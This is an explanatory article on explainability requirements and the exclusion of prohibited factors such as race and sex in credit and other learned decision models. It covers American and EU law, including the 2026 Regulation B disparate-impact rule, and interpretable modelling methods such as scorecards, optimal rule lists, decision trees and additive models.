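# Explainability constraints on learned decision systems and the exclusion of prohibited factors

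## What does it mean to limit a model to reasons that can be stated?

Lenders, insurers, employers and public bodies often use statistical models fitted to past cases to make decisions about people. Two kinds of restriction commonly apply to these models. An *explainability constraint* requires the model to use only patterns that people can state, and a stricter form requires that people can also justify them. An exclusion rule forbids decisions from depending on a characteristic such as race or sex, called a *prohibited factor*.

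Both restrictions are older than machine learning. American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, and the same law bars them from basing decisions on race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Credit therefore has the most developed rules and evidence of any field. According to FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), learned models were already effectively deciding tens of thousands of consumer and small-business credit applications every week.

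### A score and a rule for acting on it

Suppose a lender wants to predict default using records of past borrowers. Each record contains some facts about a borrower (income, debts, payment history, length of employment) and whether that person repaid. A learning algorithm uses these records to find a function that turns the facts into a number. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, write the ideal version of this number as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that a person with facts x will default (Y = 1).

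The lender also needs a rule for acting on the score, usually a cut-off above which it refuses the loan. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt call this a threshold classifier in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. The score and the rule together make up a *decision agent*. In other settings, the learned part may be a policy, which maps situations to actions, such as a position in a board game to a move.

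The right cut-off for refusing a loan depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender D, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs it R in lost business. Lending to a person with default probability r then has an expected cost of r × D, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − r) × R. Lending is cheaper whenever r is below R / (R + D). If the two mistakes cost the same, the cut-off is one half. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the scikit-learn software library, uses German credit data in which accepting a bad risk costs five times as much as refusing a good one. This formula then gives a cut-off of one sixth. With the same model, an applicant with a 30 per cent chance of default would get the loan if the costs were equal but be refused at five to one.

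The usual measure of how well the score ranks people is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Another chapter of the same textbook, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, puts a typical deployed model between 0.7 and 0.8, so in roughly a quarter of such pairs, the borrower who repaid gets the worse score.

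Either part of a decision agent can break a restriction. A lender could train its score without any data on sex and then apply a stricter cut-off to women. Human review adds a further difficulty, because reading the model cannot reveal the reviewer's reasons. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, imagine one creditor that automatically rejects everyone above a 50 per cent predicted risk, and a local credit union that sends everyone between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer. The two could use identical models, but the loan officer's reasons would decide the credit union's close cases.

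### Stating a pattern and justifying it

Calls for explainable decisions tend to combine three demands: that people can state the pattern behind a decision, that they can justify it, and that a given factor plays no part in it. Selbst and Barocas separate the first two. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work through them. Their minimum test of understanding is simulation, meaning that a person can work out the output from the inputs. They call a model nonintuitive when people can read the rule but cannot give a sensible account of why the relationship holds. A good description of the rules fixes the first problem but not the second, because it does not explain why the rules are what they are.

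In one hiring example, a company found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could state that rule in a sentence, but it is much less clear whether it is a decent ground for choosing between applicants. The company's chief analytics officer speculated that installing a browser is a sign of an informed consumer, but the link may also be a coincidence.

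Credit scoring has produced similar rules. Selbst and Barocas cite a real scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 points for the two years after that. Applicants did not score 39 again until they had stayed seven and a half years. Each rule is easy to understand, but it is unclear why a newcomer should be a better risk than someone who has lived at the same address for two years.

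Reading a rule sometimes makes it obvious that the rule is unjustified. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model on hospital records to predict complications from pneumonia, and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was true of the records because asthma patients monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and received faster and more focused treatment. Using the rule to decide who could safely wait would have been dangerous, and medical experts could see this at once because they could read the model and knew about asthma. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had picked out skin cancer instead. Nobody would have had a ready explanation of why that pattern was or wasn't justified. Reading a model lets experts judge patterns that are obviously good or bad, but it doesn't tell them whether strange ones are justified.

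Scholars disagree about what to do when a model relies on a strange pattern. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a hiring model that uses musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a protected group. If the employer cannot explain why taste should predict performance, they would presume that the model is really detecting group membership and require the employer to prove otherwise. Pauline Kim similarly argues that a model should be illegal if it has a disparate effect and rests on a relationship nobody can explain. Selbst and Barocas reply that musical taste might track some unobserved trait that affects job performance and has nothing to do with the group. They add that intuition also errs by approving false patterns that sound familiar. Much of the disagreement is about who carries the burden of proof. The legal proposals would exclude a strange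 pattern unless the model's user can defend it, whereas researchers working on readable models keep it until someone shows that it is wrong.

Selbst and Barocas allow that a model could be justified even if nobody can state its patterns. American employment law requires a "manifest relationship" between a test and job performance. They argue that a model as a whole can have this relationship, even if no single input looks relevant, provided that it validly predicts an outcome that plainly matters for the job. The justification would then lie partly in records of which target the developers chose, which data they collected, and which alternatives they dropped.

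An example in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* shows the weakness of relying on prediction alone. A coach picks runners by the colour of their shoes. This works because the only supplier makes large sizes in blue and small sizes in red, and in this group runners with bigger feet are faster. The rule would pass validation on past runners, but it would fail if the supplier changed the colours, and a coach who knew only that blue shoes predict speed could not anticipate this.

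### Leaving a factor out

A rule that can be stated in full can still use a prohibited factor. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints a complete machine-learned model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, built from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. The model is short enough to apply in one's head, but its first condition depends on sex. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts that takes in more than 130 factors.

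CORELS, the algorithm that produced the list, can also search for the best list that doesn't use sex. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino et al., 2017) restricts it to age and prior convictions. The resulting list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three. It is just as easy to read, but it no longer predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no priors and now predicts it for a 19-year-old woman with two. The shorter list still wouldn't be acceptable everywhere, because it relies on age, which American credit law also restricts.

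A factor can be off limits even when it predicts well and everyone understands why it does. Many American states limit how far car insurers may consider extraordinary life circumstances, such as the death of a spouse or child. A bereavement may well lead to financial hardship, and hardship to more claims. The objection, according to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, is that people have no control over such events.

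The reverse case is a *blind model*, one trained without the prohibited factor among its inputs. A neural network with hundreds of input variables is blind to race if race is not one of them, and an auditor can confirm this from the list of inputs without understanding how the network uses them. So a model can meet the exclusion rule, read literally, even if nobody can state any of the patterns it has learned.

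The literal reading may not be enough, because of proxies. A *proxy* is a permitted variable, or a combination of permitted variables, that carries information about a prohibited factor (some definitions are stricter). Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many similarly weak clues, which together can support a fairly accurate guess.

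### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

A developer can meet a demand for stated patterns in two broad ways. One is to build an *interpretable model*, whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, such as the rule lists from Florida or a scorecard that adds up a handful of points. The other is to train a model too complex to read and then produce a *post-hoc explanation*, a simplified account of that model. For instance, a developer might fit a small decision tree to a neural network's outputs and present the tree as a description of the network.

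The choice affects whether anyone can tell if a factor has been left out. Rudin considers a complex model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model, fitted to imitate the first, might reproduce most of its predictions with a rule that the person will be arrested because they are black. That rule would summarize the outputs accurately but misdescribe the calculation, which never used race. Conversely, an imitation built from permitted variables could match a model that does use race.

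Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models, and doubts that these models have to be less accurate. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, distrust post-hoc explanations as much as Rudin does, but think that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate.

### Treatment and impact

Discrimination law distinguishes between using a factor and affecting a group. *Disparate treatment* means deciding on the basis of a prohibited factor, as when a credit scorecard adds points for being married. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, notes that it does not require proof of prejudice or a conscious intent to discriminate. *Disparate impact* arises when a lender applies a neutral rule to everyone and the rule burdens one group more. For example, a lender might refuse all applicants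 with less than two years at their current address, where one ethnic group moves house more often than others. The rule may still be lawful if it serves a business necessity and no less discriminatory alternative exists. The nearest concepts in European law are direct and indirect discrimination.

Blinding a model to a prohibited factor removes the plainest form of disparate treatment but does not by itself address disparate impact. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) points out that American regulators still treat deliberately choosing a proxy for that factor as intentional disparate treatment, even under a new federal rule. Under that rule, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the main credit discrimination statute does not cover disparate impact.

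### Why institutions impose these limits

Part of the motive is that people should be able to contest a decision. A loan applicant can tell a loan officer that the credit file contains a mistake, but an automated process may not allow this. Mistakes are common enough to matter. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, most forms with 130 entries will contain an error. The figure is about 73 per cent if the errors are independent. A person who knows that the decision depended on age and number of prior offences can quickly check both.

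Other people need reasons for other purposes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes the builders of a system, who want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, from the people it is applied to, who want to know whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. FinRegLab calls transparency a threshold question because, without it, neither a lender nor its regulator can judge whether a model relies on sound and fair relationships.

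Another hope is that having to give reasons will itself discourage discrimination. In the United States, a refused credit applicant typically receives a few *reason codes*, short standard statements such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A 1976 Senate report argued that creditors would be deterred from discriminating only if they knew they had to explain their decisions. Selbst and Barocas are sceptical. The requirement does deter lenders from using race directly, since they would have to lie on the notice. But a lender that relied on a known proxy could truthfully name the proxy as its reason. The applicant also sees only one refusal and cannot know how other applications were decided.

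## What do laws require models to explain and to leave out?

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act excludes certain factors from lending decisions and requires lenders to explain refusals. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin and age. Congress also extended protection to applicants who receive public assistance or have exercised their rights under federal consumer credit law. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

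### What American lenders must leave out

Regulation B lets a lender consider any information it obtains, so long as it does not use the information to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The regulation has no list of approved variables, and a lender doesn't have to show in advance why a variable such as length of residence should predict default.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which amended the regulation in April 2026, includes official commentary that lets a credit scoring system use age but no other prohibited basis. A system that uses age must be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and the lender must keep checking the system against its own data, for example by comparing delinquency rates across score bands.

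The system also may not count old age against anyone. Under Regulation B, elderly applicants, defined as those aged 62 or over, must get at least as many points for their age as the most favoured younger group. If a lender's data would justify 10 points at age 25, 25 points at 50 and 18 points at 70, the lender may use the first two values but must raise the third to at least 25. A lender that relies on judgment instead of a qualifying scoring system may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether someone near retirement will have enough income to repay a long loan.

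The exception shows that Congress had reasons beyond poor predictive power for excluding these factors. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, quotes a 1976 Senate report on characteristics that "are, and must be, irrelevant to a credit judgment". Because these characteristics "must be" irrelevant, a lender would have to leave sex out of a learned model even if including it improved the model's predictions.

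### Reasons for a refusal

Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. It must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the refusal was based on internal policy, is not sufficient. The official commentary adds that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

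This duty requires lenders to state their reasons but not to justify them. According to the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender can therefore keep using the kind of strange pattern that worries Selbst and Barocas, as long as it discloses the pattern.

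Some models are so complex that the lender may not know the principal factors in a decision. In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that the model's complexity does not excuse the lender from giving them. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025.

Another circular, from September 2023, dealt with lenders that use unusual data. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit, and the Bureau warned lenders against ticking the nearest one when the real reason was something else. For instance, if an algorithm refuses applicants because of their profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be an adequate reason.

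The circulars set out how the Bureau read the law, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing a circular doesn't release lenders from it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the 2026 rule also left the notice requirements unchanged. Lenders still have to work out which inputs led to a refusal, which is a separate technical problem.

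### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

The April rule's largest change was to how Regulation B treats neutral criteria. Since 1977, the regulation had recognised an "effects test", its name for disparate-impact liability. Under that test, a lender that required applicants to have lived at their current address for two years could be liable for the requirement's unequal effect on an ethnic group, even if the effect was unintended.

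Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The new commentary makes an exception for neutral criteria that work as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that ground. Applicants who object to the residence requirement would therefore have to show that the lender adopted or applied it to favour or disfavour an ethnic group.

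The legality of a learned model therefore depends largely on how its variables were chosen. A learning algorithm might select short residence from hundreds of candidates because it predicts default, without anyone having considered ethnicity. Under the wording of the new commentary, the resulting model would not break the rule, even if its inputs together revealed an applicant's ethnicity quite accurately. The same model would be unlawful if a manager had added the variable to exclude an ethnic group.

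The case is harder when a developer discovers a variable's effect on a group and keeps the variable because it is profitable. The Office of Legal Counsel regards it as intentional discrimination when a lender chooses a neutral characteristic because the lender expects it to correlate with a protected one. Its example, from employment law, is an employer who targets workers with a particular pension status on the assumption that they are older. Keeping a variable despite a known correlation does not obviously fit this description. A court might still treat the developer's knowledge as evidence of intent, and the Office accepts that disparate impacts may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination.

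The CFPB declined to settle how much evidence is enough to establish disparate treatment. One industry group had asked it to confirm that statistical imbalances alone cannot do so, and the Bureau replied that courts are better placed to decide. Other commenters asked it to confirm that lenders may keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicants to check their own compliance, but the Bureau considered that subject too detailed for a regulation.

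The April rule also restricts lenders that want to use a prohibited factor to help a group. The Act allows special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow. Under the rule, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

### The argument over the Act's wording

The CFPB bases its argument on a comparison with other civil rights statutes. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that courts must read an antidiscrimination law to cover disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to refuse a home or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Federal employment statutes forbid employers to "otherwise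 adversely affect" a worker's status. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited basis, and the CFPB concludes that nothing in this wording refers to effects.

The Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion in a June 2026 opinion that the Federal Trade Commission had requested. The opinion adds a causal argument that if a lender takes no account of a characteristic, the decision would have been the same had the characteristic been different, so the lender did not decide on that basis. This argument works if everything else about the applicant stays fixed. It has little bearing on permitted variables that differ between groups, which are the usual subject of disparate-impact claims.

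In 2018 the same office informally advised the CFPB that the Act could reasonably be read to cover disparate impact. At that time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024, so the office now asks which reading is best.

Opponents of the rule reply that the Act's wording does point to effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group suing the CFPB, observes in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate-impact liability. Congress passed the Act three years later, and the Senate report on the 1976 amendments cited *Griggs* as a guide to applying the Act. The CFPB answers that the Court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably,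 and that a committee report cannot supply words missing from the statute.

Opponents also cite the Act's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider how far a creditor's violation was intentional. They infer that some violations must be unintentional. The Bureau thinks the provision may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as purposeful and reckless conduct.

The two sides also disagree about what Congress's inaction means. Bills in 1995 and 1997 would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination, but neither passed. The Alliance takes this as a sign that Congress accepted disparate-impact liability. The Bureau gives little weight to a failure to amend, and notes that few appeals courts had ruled on whether the Act covers disparate impact. By its count, two had found that it does, with limited discussion, and two had assumed so without deciding.

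*Inclusive Communities* itself is the most awkward precedent for the Bureau. One section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any person" in real-estate transactions because of race and other characteristics. Like the credit statute, this section has no phrase about effects, yet the Court held that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau points to a neighbouring exemption that lets property appraisers consider factors other than the prohibited ones, which would be pointless unless neutral factors could otherwise create liability. The credit statute's exceptions, such as the one for age, only excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. This difference is real, but it means the Bureau's case depends on more than the absence of words about effects.

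The textual dispute reflects a disagreement about how liability affects lenders. The Bureau worries that lenders will consider race and sex in order to avoid disparities, and that they will delay useful innovations, including AI models that could expand access to credit. Its opponents argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision, and that a model trained on past lending can reproduce past discrimination. The Bureau responds that if neutral policies with unequal effects escape liability, Congress chose that result.

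### The lawsuits and what other laws still require

The Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. Besides the textual arguments, they object that the Bureau allowed only 32 days for comments, a period that included Thanksgiving, and that it did not properly analyse costs and benefits. They also dispute the authority of its acting director, Russell Vought. The Bureau replies that people had enough time to comment, since it received about 64,500 comments, many of them detailed.

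Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis to lenders. SolasAI makes software that detects and reduces discrimination in credit models. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, both have lost work as lenders adjust to the rule. They have an interest in the outcome of the case, but the CFPB itself expects that some lenders may put less effort into reviewing neutral policies that could exclude some rural borrowers.

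The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. The last written argument is due on 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The blog expects an appeal whichever side wins and suggests the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau.

A second challenge began in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a state association of community development corporations. The National Consumer Law Center is among their lawyers.

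Disparate-impact claims over lending remain possible under other laws despite the rule. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but the right to bring these claims comes from the statute, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015. Credit cards, car loans and personal loans usually fall outside the Act. Applicants for these can turn to state law, and NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

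Applicants can also still argue in federal court that the Bureau has misread the Act, because judges no longer have to defer to its interpretation. A lender that operates nationally therefore has much more reason to keep testing its models for unequal effects than one that offers only car loans in a state with weak protections.

### Explanations under European law

Under European discrimination law, a firm can be liable for using neutral criteria even if it did not intend to discriminate. A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the firm has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. EU rules on goods and services apply this test to ethnic origin and sex, and they also bar insurers from setting prices by sex.

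The right to an explanation comes mainly from data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When it allows such a decision, the person can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules can also cover a credit bureau that only calculates a score and leaves the decision to the lender. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

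In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. An acceptable explanation might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

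The kind of explanation the Court suggested could be more useful than an American reason code. An applicant might learn that two more years at the same address would have changed the outcome, rather than just seeing "length of residence" listed as a factor. But the European right is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to automated decisions. American lenders must give reasons for a refusal even when a loan officer made the decision.

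The Court also ruled that a firm cannot refuse an explanation merely by claiming that its model is a trade secret. The firm must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the right to an explanation to some decisions that people make with a model's help. It classifies as high-risk the systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud, and many systems used in hiring and public benefits. Under Article 86, if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation. The explanation must cover the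 system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias

A developer usually needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity to test whether a model treats ethnic groups differently. In the United States, Regulation B limits the information lenders may collect, but it lets them collect some otherwise barred information to test their own lending. They may not use that information to judge an applicant's creditworthiness.

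European developers face a similar obstacle because the GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and certain other sensitive matters. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list, so developers do not need this exception to test for differences between men and women.

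Under the AI Act as adopted, Article 86 and the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would let developers of AI systems that are not high-risk also use sensitive data to correct bias.

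## How is a model built so that every pattern in it can be read?

A lender that has to give reasons for its refusals can do so more easily with a model that people can read. Developers usually get such a model by restricting its form before they fit it to data, such as to a table of points, a short list of rules or a sum of curves. A weaker restriction leaves the form open but fixes the direction in which a variable can move the score.

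### Scorecards

A *scorecard* assigns points to facts about a person and adds them up. Here is an invented one for predicting default:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | −3 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Uses more than 60 per cent of available credit | +1 |
| Has held the same job for five years or more | −1 |

The lender converts the total, s, into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). One applicant missed a payment last year and uses 80 per cent of her available credit, but has been in the same job for six years. Her total is −3 + 2 + 1 − 1 = −1, which gives a 27 per cent chance of default. Without the missed payment, her total would be −3 and her risk about 5 per cent. Each extra point multiplies the odds of default by e, or about 2.7, whatever else is in the application.

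The German credit example used a cut-off of one sixth. A total of −2 means a risk of 12 per cent, which is below that cut-off, so the lender would refuse only applicants who score −1 or more. The whole decision agent, including this rule, is short enough to write on an index card.

Experts sometimes write scorecards without fitting them to data. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS2, which doctors use to assess stroke risk. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9 per cent at zero points to 18.2 per cent at six.

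Statisticians more often choose some variables, fit a logistic regression and round the coefficients to whole numbers. Rounding can remove variables that together have a large effect. If three variables each have a coefficient of 0.4, rounding drops all three from the model, although an applicant with all three has 3.3 times the odds of default of an applicant with none.

Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, avoids this by searching directly among whole-number scorecards, for example those with points between −5 and 5. It minimises

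average loss + C0 × (number of variables with non-zero points).

The loss for one past borrower is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and −1 if not. It is close to zero when the score s strongly predicts the correct outcome, and large when s strongly predicts the wrong one. C0 is the penalty for each variable in the model, so a variable that lowers the average loss by less than C0 isn't worth including. Developers can add other requirements, such as a maximum of three age thresholds or a limit on how far the model's predictions may differ between two groups. They can also require the points for a missed payment to be zero or more, so that missing a payment never lowers the predicted risk of default.

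Ten variables with 11 possible values each allow about 26 billion scorecards, too many for RiskSLIM to try them all. The loss is a bowl-shaped function of the points, so a flat plane that touches the bowl at one scorecard lies on or below it everywhere else. Several planes together form a rough underestimate of the loss. A computer can find the minimum of this underestimate without going back to the data, and no permitted scorecard can have a loss below that minimum. Adding planes narrows the gap between the minimum and the loss of the best scorecard found so far. When the gap closes, the algorithm has proved that no permitted scorecard does better on the training data.

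Without the proof of optimality, the developer of a scorecard that performs badly can't tell whether the search missed a better one or the requirements were too strict. But proofs take time. In one test with 50,000 artificial records and 20 variables, Ustun and Rudin had a scorecard within 10 per cent of the optimum after nine minutes, but needed almost four hours to find the best one. *FasterRisk* (2022) identifies scale as RiskSLIM's main difficulty and offers an alternative that returns a pool of good scorecards, so a reviewer who objects to one can choose another.

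### Rule lists and trees

CORELS, the algorithm behind the Florida rule lists, has a similar objective. It minimises

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

There are far too many lists to check one by one. With 100 candidate conditions, there are about 970,000 ways to choose and order three of them, and more than 9 billion for five. CORELS uses a method called *branch and bound*. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and abandons a partial list once it can prove that no way of completing it would produce the best list. It can prove this because a rule list applies the first rule that fits a person, so rules added at the bottom cannot undo mistakes made higher up.

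For example, the best list so far might have three rules and misclassify 30 per cent of cases, so its R is 0.33. CORELS then tries two opening rules that together already misclassify 32 per cent. Every list that starts this way has an R of at least 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34, so the algorithm can discard them all. If the two rules misclassified only 30.5 per cent, the bound would be 0.325, which is below 0.33. But a further rule would raise the bound to 0.335, so CORELS only has to check the two-rule list itself.

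The penalty also prevents rules based on only a few people. Deleting a rule lowers the penalty by λ and, at worst, makes the list misclassify everyone the rule had classified. So every rule in an optimal list must classify at least a fraction λ of the cases. With λ at 0.01 and 10,000 past borrowers, each rule must classify at least 100 people.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* reports that, on data sets with thousands of people and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS generally finds the best list in seconds and proves it is the best within about 10 minutes. The proof covers only the training data, so developers still need to test the list on new cases.

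A decision tree is more flexible than a rule list of the same depth because each branch can continue with different questions. The standard algorithm for growing a tree is greedy. It picks the question that best separates the current cases, repeats this within each branch, and never revisits earlier choices. It can therefore miss patterns that depend on two questions together. For example, if defaults are common among large loans with short terms and small loans with long terms, but rare otherwise, neither loan size nor term length might predict default on its own, so a greedy algorithm would have no basis for choosing either.

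*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, an algorithm that searches over whole trees instead. It minimises the loss plus a penalty of λ for each leaf, which is an end point where the tree makes a prediction. It prunes much as CORELS does. However a partial tree is finished, its total cannot fall below the errors in the leaves that GOSDT has decided not to split further plus the penalty for the leaves so far. GOSDT also identifies each subproblem by the people in it. Asking about income and then housing can lead to the same group as asking about housing and then income, and GOSDT solves the problem for that group only once.

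The loss can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. A lender could give bad loans five times the weight of lost customers, or optimise the AUC instead.

The resulting trees can be much smaller. On a standard test problem, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a greedy tree with 16 leaves and an optimal one with nine. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite a study in which people rated trees with fewer leaves as easier to interpret.

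Finding the best tree is a hard computational problem, and in 2021 the leading methods could handle only tens of yes-or-no variables in a reasonable time. A variable such as income counts as many of these, because each possible threshold becomes a separate yes-or-no variable. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices reduce performance most near the top of a tree and very little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly at the top and greedily below, which makes it over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods with almost no loss in performance.

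### Additive models

Scorecards and rules cut variables such as age into bands. A *generalized additive model* gives each variable its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

log odds = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp).

A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a set of steps. Developers usually shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and put the overall level in β0. Otherwise, they could raise one curve and lower another by the same amount, and the predictions would stay the same. With this convention, a value above zero means higher risk than average.

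In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. In their model, a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log odds of death. One point would raise a 10 per cent risk to about 23 per cent.

The *explainable boosting machine* is a popular way to learn the curves. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure that starts from the same prediction for everyone and adjusts it one variable at a time. For age, it might fit a very small decision tree using only age and find that patients over 66 died more often than the model currently predicts. It adds a small fraction of this correction, perhaps a hundredth, to the age curve. It then fits another small tree to the remaining errors using the next variable. After the last variable it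 goes back to the first, and it may repeat the cycle thousands of times.

Ordinary boosting also adds up many small trees, but each tree may use any mixture of variables, so nobody can read the total. Here every tree uses a single variable, so all the age trees add up to one age curve. Because each tree makes only a small change, the order of the variables matters little. The software also repeats the process on random resamples of the data and averages the results. The spread between those results shows which parts of a curve are uncertain.

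Some patterns involve two variables at once. In the pneumonia data, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients, which separate curves for age and cancer cannot show. After fitting the single curves, the algorithm ranks all pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they explain, and adds the best few. The pneumonia model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 variables. A reader can view each pair as a heat map, with one variable on each axis and colour showing the risk.

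The finished model makes a prediction by looking up one number for each variable or pair and adding the numbers. It works this way with any number of terms, but reading them all becomes impractical as the number grows. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. They sorted the terms by how much each one raised a particular patient's risk instead of trying to read them all. For one patient with a 93 per cent predicted chance of readmission, the top of the list showed 19 hospital stays in the previous 12 months. A doctor can check an explanation like this for one patient, but the model's other patterns can be readable without anyone having reviewed them.

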